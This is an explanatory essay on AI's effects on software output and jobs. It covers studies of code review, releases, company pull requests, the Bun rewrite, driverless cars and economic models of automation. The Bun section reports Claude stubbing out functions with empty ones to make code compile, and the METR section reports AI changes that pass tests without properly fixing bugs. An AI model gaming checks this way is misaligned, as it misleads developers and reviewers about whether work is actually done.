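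People can usually report what they did, such as whether they used AI or what they used it for. They have much more trouble estimating how long the same work would have taken without it, because they have to imagine this rather than recall it. Repeating the survey at intervals would help if the error stays about the same, because the error would then cancel out when the results are compared. METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both figures in 2026, so the comparison also relies on memory. METR would like to survey the same people again, and recommends that AI companies ask managers, who see the work of more than one person.

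Even an accurate report from one worker leaves out the extra work for colleagues. METR's first experiment counted the time developers spent revising their code after a review, but not the reviewers' time. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports on data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

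## Quick prototypes and finished products

Output can rise while bugs and incidents rise faster still, because writing code is only part of making software that people can rely on.

A prototype is a first version that shows something can work, without the checks and upkeep that regular use requires. Work has production quality when customers or colleagues can depend on it. AI has made prototypes very cheap. The owner of a dental practice can ask a chatbot for an online booking page and have one in minutes, and it will probably accept a name and a time and show a confirmation. Before patients can use it, someone has to take care of things that a demonstration doesn't need:

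- Unusual cases: two patients pick the same slot in the same second, or a parent books for three children at once.
- Security: the page stores names and treatments, and strangers will try to get at them.
- Fit with existing systems: the receptionist still takes bookings by phone, so the page and the practice's calendar have to agree.
- Testing: someone has to try all these cases, and try them again after every change.
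- Upkeep: next spring the company that sends the text reminders changes its system, and the reminders stop.
- Responsibility: when a patient turns up for an appointment that doesn't exist, someone has to answer for it and be able to fix the cause.

Other kinds of work have similar requirements. A draft contract, for example, has to fit the client's earlier contracts, and a lawyer has to take responsibility for it.

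Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, compared the costs of a simple program and a finished product in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He started from a program that its author can run on the machine where they wrote it. He estimated that a product anyone can run, repair and extend costs three times as much, because it needs thorough testing and documentation, and that making the program work as part of a larger system also triples the cost. A finished, integrated product needs both, so it costs about nine times as much as the original program.

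Brooks based this rule of thumb on experience and gave no data. By his numbers, a tool that wrote the original program for free would save only a ninth of the total cost. But AI can also write tests and documentation, so the saving now depends on how much of the other eight ninths it can do.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether AI-written code that passes automated tests would also satisfy a program's maintainers. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source programs. An AI model gets a description of a problem, such as a bug, and changes the code, which is then tested. In real open-source projects, a maintainer also reads each change and decides whether to accept it.

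METR paid four active maintainers from three of the programs to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To account for this, METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

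Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change. Some changes worked but were badly written, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Others fixed the problem but broke something else, and others passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Poor style belongs under upkeep because it makes the next change harder. METR also asked how far each change had got towards being acceptable. The gap was about as large when everything above 80% counted as a success, so the maintainers weren't just objecting to finishing touches.

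Tests can be wrong in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems on which the best models' scores had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details the instructions never mentioned, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Scores on such tests can therefore understate or overstate production quality.

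METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. The human fixes were small, changing about 17 lines on average. All the models are now more than a year old, so the 50% figure is probably out of date. The reason for the gap still applies, because a test checks only what its author thought of.

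Microsoft's experience gives an idea of what happens when AI does get feedback. The company tried an AI coding agent on dotnet/runtime, which it describes as one of the most scrutinised open-source codebases in the world. According to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, the team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests in ten months. The reported success rate was 67.9%, which presumably leaves out requests that were still open. The rate was highest for cleanup work, at 84.7%, and lowest for attempts to make the program faster, at 54.5%. Proper setup instructions raised the overall rate from 41.7% to about 71%, which supports METR's guess about better instructions. But people chose which tasks to give the agent, and the team found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the slowest step.

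### How much of the extra code reaches a release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gains from AI at each stage of software production. They used public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and Microsoft's records of AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers.

The researchers matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one who showed no sign of using AI. They took the second developer's activity from the same week one year earlier, because by 2025 many people who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. They compared how much each developer's output had changed from its earlier level. The figures below are for 21 to 30 weeks after first use, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

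The study covers three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and come back with a finished pull request. The table gives the increase in output at each stage, in percent:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
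| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for others to use). Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human steps such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, which AI had sped up much less than coding. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* also lists maintaining and updating the product as work that now causes delays.

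Lines of code are the least reliable measure in the table, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. But this can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. The gains might also reflect people picking up new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To test this, the three economists looked at developers who started using Docker, an ordinary tool for packaging software. Their commits rose by 23%, far less than the 109% for developers using supervised agents, so busyness could account for only a small part of the gain.

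The last column needs more caution than the rest. It adds up effects from different groups of people, those who started using autocomplete in 2022 and those who started using agents in 2025. The release figure also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves but could still help someone publish one. The figure varies a lot between tools, with releases rising by 29% among people who took up Claude Code and hardly at all among those who took up GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

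A release is also an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that publishes monthly will still publish 12 releases a year even if AI lets it put twice as much into each one. The data cover only public projects, so they miss most of the software that companies write for themselves. I would therefore trust the table's overall pattern, that gains shrink towards the finished product, more than the exact 30%.

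Counts of how much code AI writes call for similar caution. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US, but that it had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also increased, and the number of new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

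Many of the extra apps may be unfinished prototypes, but people also have limited time for apps, so a well-made one can go unnoticed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also ends in spring 2026, so some apps may not have had time to attract users.

### One company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence from an ordinary company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told the engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

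The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times their monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Part of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used AI, so He and colleagues can't be sure AI caused all of it. They compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the output of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. AI's effect on the company's output probably lies between the two figures.

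The gain in pull requests doesn't seem to come from employees splitting up their work under pressure to double the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a previously merged change, fell slightly even as AI came to write about 90% of all pull requests, so quality didn't visibly collapse. This is evidence against the idea that AI only produces throwaway code, since the company merged these changes into a product that other businesses use.

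But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Counting reverts therefore misses code that works today but will be hard to change next year, as well as problems that developers fix with a new change. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so bug fixes made up a larger share of the total. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers finally had time for old bugs or were fixing new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

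The company also shifted some of its code review from people to AI. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the target and 68% by the end, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI grew from 19% to 84%. So the company's steady acceptance rate doesn't show that its AI-written code would have satisfied METR's maintainers, because the company's own standard for acceptance was changing. If the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, the company has automated part of the step from prototype to product. If they don't, it has put off that work. The study doesn't have the two years of data on outages and repairs that would help settle this.

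AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older projects. This fits METR's first timing experiment, in which AI slowed down experienced developers working on large, mature programs. At the dental practice, too, connecting the page to the old calendar is probably harder than making the page.

The results of He and Demirer are more consistent than they first seem. Both studies found large increases in pull requests. He and colleagues stopped there, while Demirer and colleagues also measured releases and users, where most of the gain had disappeared. Nobody has measured whether the company's customers got twice as much useful software. The researchers consider the company an unusually good case because it had no limits on AI spending and its managers were keen on the tools. They suggest treating its gain as an upper bound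 for the average firm.

### The rewrite of Bun

In 2026 AI rewrote Bun, a large program that many developers use to run and package JavaScript code. The new version reached regular use much faster than Brooks's rule would suggest. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI translated 535,496 lines in 11 days.

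Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes and another corrected them. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, Claude got code to compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and he had to tell the reviewing copies to reject these workarounds.

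The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year to do the rewrite. He adds that Bun would never have spent a year on it, so it didn't take work away from three engineers.

Sumner writes that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, because a team that spends a year on one can't fix bugs or add features in the meantime. With one engineer closely monitoring Claude Code, Bun's rewrite took less than two weeks, so this objection was much weaker.

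People depend on the new Bun, so the rewrite is a serious objection to the view that AI can only make prototypes. But a rewrite starts with most of the difficult decisions already made. The old Bun already defined nearly everything the new one should do. If Claude didn't know how to handle a strange file name or a dropped connection, it could look up what the Zig version did. That version had been shaped by years of users' complaints. It was also already divided into 1,448 files, which made it possible to share the work among many agents.

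Bun's existing tests were just as important. They are written in TypeScript and check what the program does, regardless of the language it is written in, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. On one system, they made about 1.4 million checks. People had written the tests over years for the old program, so Claude couldn't pass by writing easier ones. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

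By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and the tests had missed, all since fixed. In one, Claude had put in a small temporary value for the size of a table and nobody had replaced it, so Bun's limit for long file names dropped from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached it. In another, a line that both checked a condition and did other useful work disappeared from the released version, because Rust removes that kind of check when it builds the final program. The development version still worked, so the fault was easy to overlook.

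Work also continued after the rewrite passed the tests. Sumner merged it on 14 May 2026 and wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. His team then put it through 11 rounds of automated security review and continuously tested its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) with odd input. Anthropic shipped the new Bun inside its product Claude Code on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it in his copy a month later and concluded that it was running on millions of devices, although Bun's latest numbered release was still the Zig version.

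Going from passing every test to first wide use took about three times as long as the rewrite itself, which is still remarkably quick for a program of this size. The extra time suggests that part of the gap Brooks described between a prototype and a finished product remained, even with one of the best test collections a project could have.

AI may not need an existing program to work from. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers started from an empty folder, with AI agents writing the code. After five months it had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. This is better evidence that AI can build something new on a large scale than a rewrite is. But lines and pull requests come early in Demirer and colleagues' chain, and they don't measure how well the product worked for its users. The engineers also had to decide what to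 build and how to tell whether it was right, both of which the old version supplied for Bun.

### Which kinds of work come with good checks

Bun's tests were so valuable because they were quick to run, did not come from the AI doing the work, and covered most of what users care about. In the delegation formula, they reduced both the time spent checking (R) and the share of serious errors that go undetected (q). A job is much closer to automation when checks like these are applied to the AI's output than when an expert has to read everything.

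Few jobs have checks this good for everything they involve, but many have them for some of it:

| Work | What a quick check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a program to a new language | Whether the old tests still pass | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Bookkeeping | Whether the books match the bank statement | Whether each payment is in the right category |
| Translating a manual | Whether all numbers and part names are there | Whether a reader could misunderstand a warning |
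| Writing a legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument |
| Designing a new product | Whether it meets the stated measurements | Whether anyone wants it |

I expect AI to reach production quality first on the work in the middle column, because it can try, fail and correct itself many times before a person looks at the result. The work in the right-hand column usually needs someone who knows the customer or the field. That work takes ten minutes a day in some jobs and most of the day in others, so the table can't support a single forecast for office jobs.

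AI can write more checks, and that will move some tasks from the right-hand column towards the middle. In dotnet/runtime, about two-thirds of the lines the coding agent added were tests. But if AI misunderstands the task and writes a test based on the same misunderstanding, the work passes and is still wrong. An old program, a bank statement or a customer's complaint is useful as a check partly because the AI didn't produce it.

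The harm a mistake can do also matters. An online shop can try a new page on 1% of its visitors and go back to the old one within minutes, so its staff can find faults after release without doing much harm. Engineers can't test a new bridge this way. AI will reach regular use sooner in work that people can release gradually and undo easily, even if it is no better at that work than at other work.

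### Driverless cars from demonstration to service

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a prototype into a finished product when mistakes are dangerous and tests can't come close to covering everything that happens on the road. In 1995, a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States, while two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

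The service in one city came five years after the driverless ride on public roads and 25 years after the van. The researchers of 1995 had solved the common case of following a marked lane. Much of the remaining work was handling unusual cases, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress in the road. Each is rare, but a car that drives all day meets some of them every week. The service also needed maps, remote support staff, cleaning, insurance and permits, none of which a demonstration requires.

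Waymo's driverless cars are now a product, and people in several American cities pay to ride in them. In the company's own analyses, its cars have had fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, though Waymo has an interest in that result.

A system can have a good average record and still fail alarmingly. Suppose a driverless car with an excellent record in ordinary traffic came to a freeway closed for construction and tried to drive around the police cars blocking it. The record would be accurate, but it would come mostly from ordinary traffic, so it would be weak evidence of how the car handles closed freeways. Most human drivers would know to stop for a row of police cars, so even if nobody was hurt, a regulator would have reason to worry about what else the car might misread. "Production quality" can therefore depend on the road as well as the car, which might meet the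 standard on city streets but not on freeways.

I wouldn't use Waymo's timetable to predict when AI will do the work of bookkeepers or illustrators. Most mistakes in those jobs don't injure anyone, and AI is improving much faster now than it was in 2009. A program that can't interpret an invoice can also set it aside for a person to check the next morning, while a car at 65 miles an hour has to act immediately. An office can therefore start using AI for ordinary cases long before AI can handle the unusual ones, provided that the program can identify the unusual cases and the office still employs someone to deal with them.

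## Why automating tasks may or may not reduce the number of workers

Many forecasts of job losses multiply the number of workers by the share of their work that AI can do. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. AI can do a share s of the work in an occupation.
2. Employers hand that share over to AI.
3. Workers don't fill the freed time with other work.
4. Customers buy no more than before.
5. So employment falls by s.

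Suppose a company employs 90 clerks and AI can do a third of their work. If the first four statements are true, the company needs only 60 clerks. Anyone who expects a different number must therefore reject at least one of the four.

### Which work employers hand over

For the argument to work, s has to be the share of working time that AI saves after subtracting the time people spend instructing it and checking its results. If AI takes over 15 hours of a clerk's 40-hour week but the clerk spends five hours checking its output, s is 25%, not 37.5%. Exposure scores don't measure either figure.

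Some tasks are also hard to separate from the person who does the rest of the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) give the example of travel expenses. Nobody works as a professional receipt manager, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense.

Giving AI a single task may not be worthwhile even when AI does it well. Suppose a clerk copies figures from an invoice, compares them with the order and enters them in the ledger. If AI can do only the middle step, passing the work to AI and back may take the clerk longer than comparing the figures by hand. If AI can do all three steps, the clerk can check once at the end. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), better AI therefore brings gains only once it can do several neighbouring steps in a row. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task makes people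 better at related tasks, so they keep doing some work that AI could do until AI can take over the whole group. If these models are right, employers may automate few tasks for years and then many at once.

Set-up costs can also deter a company from automating one task in a job until AI does the rest. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. Say a company has 100 people in a job with 20 equal tasks, and each person costs $60,000 a year. Automating one task saves at most $300,000 a year, so it takes at least 33 years to pay for itself. But if AI already does the other 19 tasks and the workers spend all their time on the last one, automating it saves $6 million a year and pays for itself in 20 months.

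Imas concludes that people in jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck drivers, are at greater risk from automation than management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. This is a good reason to count the tasks in a job as well as average their scores. Having many tasks may not protect consultants for long, though, because a single general-purpose model can learn research, data analysis and slide-making, which lowers the cost of automating each of them, while a trucking company needs a specialized system for its one big task.

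Other people expect employers to switch to AI quickly. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) summarises their argument that AI can work around the clock, often for less than a person's wage. They also argue that law firms have a strong incentive to use AI wherever it works, because top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. Even on this view, employers still need people to direct AI and check its work in the short term.

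### How workers use the freed time

Most jobs combine several kinds of work, so a person who loses one task usually has others to do. Freund and Mann (2025) call this combination task bundling in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. In their model, each worker must do every task in the occupation that machines don't. When a machine takes over one task, the worker's time on each of the others grows in proportion. For example, a clerk might spend 16 hours a week on records, 15 with customers and 9 coordinating with colleagues. If AI takes over the records, the clerk spends 25 hours with customers and 15 coordinating.

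Automating record-keeping changes which clerks are most valuable. Suppose a clerk's output is √(records skill × customer skill). One clerk scores 2 with records and 1 with customers, and another scores 1 with records and 2 with customers. Both produce √2, or about 1.4. Once AI does the records equally well for both, the clerk who is better with customers produces more.

Freund and Mann estimated how such skills vary among US workers and used the estimates to project the effects of large language models. In their projections, people who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information tend to leave and lose pay, while those who are better with customers stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who had stayed out of the occupation because they were bad at processing records and now enter it. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, reports that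 average pay rises in occupations that involve a lot of record processing. That average is a poor guide to what will happen to the pay of someone already in the job, because it partly reflects a change in who does the work.

Freund and Mann's model is more useful for explaining who gains from the freed time than for explaining how many workers an employer needs. It holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so an employer in the model can always sell what the extra hours produce. But if a real company's customers have no more questions, giving its clerks ten more hours a week to answer them is pointless.

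Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI use at companies between 2010 and 2023. They used CVs to identify the employees who built AI systems at each company and what those systems did, then compared the descriptions of the systems with O*NET's task lists. From this they measured how exposed each occupation's tasks were to AI on average at each company, and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks.

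Two jobs can have the same average exposure to AI but differ in how that exposure is spread across tasks. For example, in one job with ten equal tasks, AI might do three tasks completely, while in another it might do 30% of every task. Average exposure is 30% in both, but workers in the first job can move their time to the seven tasks that AI hasn't touched. In the second, AI has reduced the need for people in every task. Hampole and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing software that files expense reports with a customer service chatbot that affects most of an agent's work.

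They found that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in average exposure cut an occupation's share of the company's employment by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which created more jobs in most of their occupations. Overall, the effects on employment were modest, although business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their employment share.

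Companies that adopt AI might have grown anyway. To account for this, the researchers relied on companies' tendency to keep recruiting from the same universities. When those universities produce more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for reasons that have little to do with the company's prospects. This makes the evidence stronger than a simple comparison, but the data mostly predate generative AI. If today's AI affects most tasks in a job, average exposure rises and may be less concentrated in a few tasks, and both changes would reduce employment.

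*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compared patents with the tasks in US census occupations and found the same pattern over a much longer period. Occupations with high average exposure to new technology tended to shrink, but less so when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no consistent link to employment.

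Employers can also change the bundle. Instead of giving all 90 clerks more time with customers, the company could assign 50 of them to customers full time and dismiss the other 40. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, gives the example of a hospital where AI reads images. The hospital could give radiologists a broader role that includes supervising the AI, or let them concentrate on consultations and hire a specialist to supervise it. Gans shows that studies that ignore this redesign can err in either direction, so bundling on its own doesn't guarantee that every worker keeps a job.

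### Whether AI takes the difficult tasks or the easy ones

Automation can also change how many people are able to do a job. Autor and Thompson call a task "expert" if it requires specialised knowledge or training. When machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. When machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls.

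Employment moved in opposite directions in two US occupations that lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks such as calculating prices and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

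In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) studied 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. They report that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18% and employment fell.

The evidence on pay is easier to interpret than the evidence on employment. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%. They acknowledge another plausible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that companies needed only so much bookkeeping and so needed fewer clerks as each became more productive. Online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work, which probably explains part of the growth in inventory clerks.

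Newer evidence conflicts with Autor and Thompson's result for employment. According to *AI Exposure Scores*, Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries and found that only automation that lowers the expertise required predicts stagnant pay and job losses. Timing may explain part of the conflict, since Autor and Thompson's figures cover almost four decades. An employer can stop advertising for experts within months, but it may take years for cheaper workers to make new services worthwhile.

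The same task can be easy work in one occupation and skilled work in another. Professors treat proofreading as a chore, but much of an editorial assistant's value comes from it. AI that proofreads well may therefore make a professor's work more specialised and an editorial assistant's less so.

### How much the slowest step limits output

Speeding up part of a job raises total output only as far as the other parts can keep up. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is near zero, both inputs are needed. For software, Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next.

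In their model, if the AI-assisted part grows by a factor A and the human part stays the same, total output grows by the factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ measures how much a small improvement in the AI-assisted part raises output at the start. With equal weights, θ is 0.5, and with σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If AI raises its part by 180%, A is 2.8, so

G = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

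A 180% increase in half the work raises output by only 24%. As A grows without limit, A^(−3) approaches zero and G approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. If people review code at the same rate as before, output can't rise by more than about 26%, however much code AI writes.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If σ were 1, the same 180% would raise output by 67%, and the gain would have no upper limit. If σ stays at 0.25 but the AI-assisted part has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, output rises by 92% and the gain is limited to 115%. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic, but an actual job's weights could be quite different.

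The calculation also assumes that nobody moves from the fast step to the slow one. Demirer and colleagues do this to keep the model manageable, and note that real developers would adjust. Suppose a team divides its time equally between writing and reviewing code, and everyone can do both. After AI makes an hour of writing 2.8 times as productive, the best division is about 32% writing and 68% reviewing. Output then rises by 52% instead of 24%. If writing took no time, everyone could review full time, and output could rise by up to 152%.

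So a bottleneck mostly protects the jobs of the people who work at it. If the people who write code can't review it, the company has more writers than it can use, even if it is short of reviewers. The reviewers' jobs are safe only as long as AI can't review code.

### What happens when AI can do the last task

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a more extreme bottleneck, in which failure at one task ruins the whole result. They took the idea from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it in 1993 after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and people do a task better when they spend more time on it.

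Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. Spending two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the others, and output rises to about 38. Output would rise slightly even if the AI did its task slightly less than half as well as the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

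The model probably overestimates this benefit, because quality doesn't keep rising in proportion to the time spent on a task. A clerk who has four hours instead of two to answer a simple email won't write a reply that is twice as good.

In the same model, the effect of partial automation on a worker's value is a poor predictor of the effect of full automation. Suppose AI does three of the four tasks and the worker spends all eight hours on the last, reaching a quality of 8. If AI's quality is 2 on every task, output is 64 with the worker and 16 without, so the worker adds 48. The worker adds 256 if AI's quality is 4, and 432 if it is 6. At 8, AI does the last task as well as the worker, who then adds nothing.

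The 26% limit comes from holding human work fixed, so it disappears in the same way once AI can also review the code and prepare the release without human checks. The formula then puts no limit on output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines eventually do all the work in the economy, even when tasks depend on each other. The model gives no date for this, so it doesn't show that full automation is close.

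People who expect AI to replace most office workers can accept everything else economists say about bottlenecks and disagree only about how long they will last. Tawil names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the economist Anton Korinek among those who expect AI to substitute for a large share of office work over roughly the next decade. Their critics expect unreliable AI and slow-moving organisations to preserve the remaining human tasks for longer. Past bottlenecks can't settle this question, so it is more useful to test AI on the tasks that people still do, especially those where an employer would have to trust AI's work without checking it.

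### Whether customers buy more

If each clerk gets more done, the company can produce the same amount with fewer clerks, or it can produce and sell more. How much more it can sell depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose output per worker rises by a share g and the price falls in proportion. The new price is 1/(1 + g) times the old one. If e is constant, customers then buy (1 + g)^e times as much. The number of workers needed is total output divided by output per worker, so employment changes by the factor

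(1 + g)^e / (1 + g) = (1 + g)^(e − 1)

If AI does a third of the clerks' work, 60 clerks can do what 90 did before, so output per worker rises by half and g is 0.5. The table shows the change in employment for this case and for AI that does 90% of the work, which makes each worker ten times as productive (g = 9):

| Elasticity of demand e | AI does a third of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
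| 0 | −33% | −90% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −68% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +22% | +216% |

In the top row, as in the original argument, customers buy no more than before. Tawil's example is four supermarket cashiers replaced by four self-service checkouts and one supervisor. A shorter queue doesn't lead people to buy many more groceries, so the shop needs fewer staff. With an elasticity of 1.5, however, the company with 90 clerks would need 110, even though AI does a third of their work.

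According to Gans, Amodei suggested in May 2026 that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10%. To keep all its lawyers busy this way, a law firm would need ten times as many cases, or its lawyers would have to spend ten times as long on the human part of each case and find clients willing to pay for it. Either is much harder than finding 50% more work.

An elasticity above 1 guarantees more jobs only if the price falls as fast as the work speeds up. That requires the workers' pay to make up nearly the whole price. Suppose clerks account for 40% of the price of a service, and other costs stay the same. If AI makes the clerks 50% more productive, the price falls by only 13%. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 24% more, but the company needs 17% fewer clerks. Keeping them all would require an elasticity of about 2.8. If the company keeps the savings as profit or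 spends them on AI, the price falls even less.

The formula leaves out customers who are attracted by better or faster service rather than a lower price. A company that uses AI may also take customers from its competitors and hire more clerks while the occupation as a whole shrinks. Elasticity can fall as a product gets cheaper, because people eventually have enough of it, so a high elasticity today is weak evidence of how much the next large price cut will raise sales.

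### Bank tellers, telephone operators and radiologists

These three occupations are common examples in debates about automation, and they have had very different outcomes. The latest US figures are:

| Occupation | What machines do | Jobs in 2025 | Projection for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | Hand out cash; later, let customers bank without visiting a branch | 339,200 | 294,500 (−13%) |
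| Telephone operators | Connect calls | 3,500 | 2,500 (−28%) |
| Radiologists | Detect some abnormalities, sharpen images and help draft reports | 32,450 | 34,120 (+5%) |

The figures for tellers come from *Tellers* and those for telephone operators from *Fastest declining occupations*, both published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures for radiologists come from *Radiologists*, a careers page at Arizona State University. For comparison, the Bureau expects total US employment to grow by 3.5%.

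Tellers kept their jobs for decades after cash machines arrived because banks opened more branches. If a machine cuts the number of tellers per branch by a third, banks need 50% more branches to employ the same number. Banks opened more branches partly because they were cheaper to run and partly because changes in banking law made them easier to open. A forecaster who looked only at a teller's tasks could have missed the later decline in teller jobs, because it happened when online banking removed customers' reason to visit a branch.

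The decline may still involve few layoffs. The Bureau expects 26,800 openings a year for tellers, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. The occupation is expected to lose about 4,500 jobs a year, far fewer than the number of people leaving, so banks can reduce the number of tellers just by hiring less. This would affect people looking for their first teller job more than current tellers.

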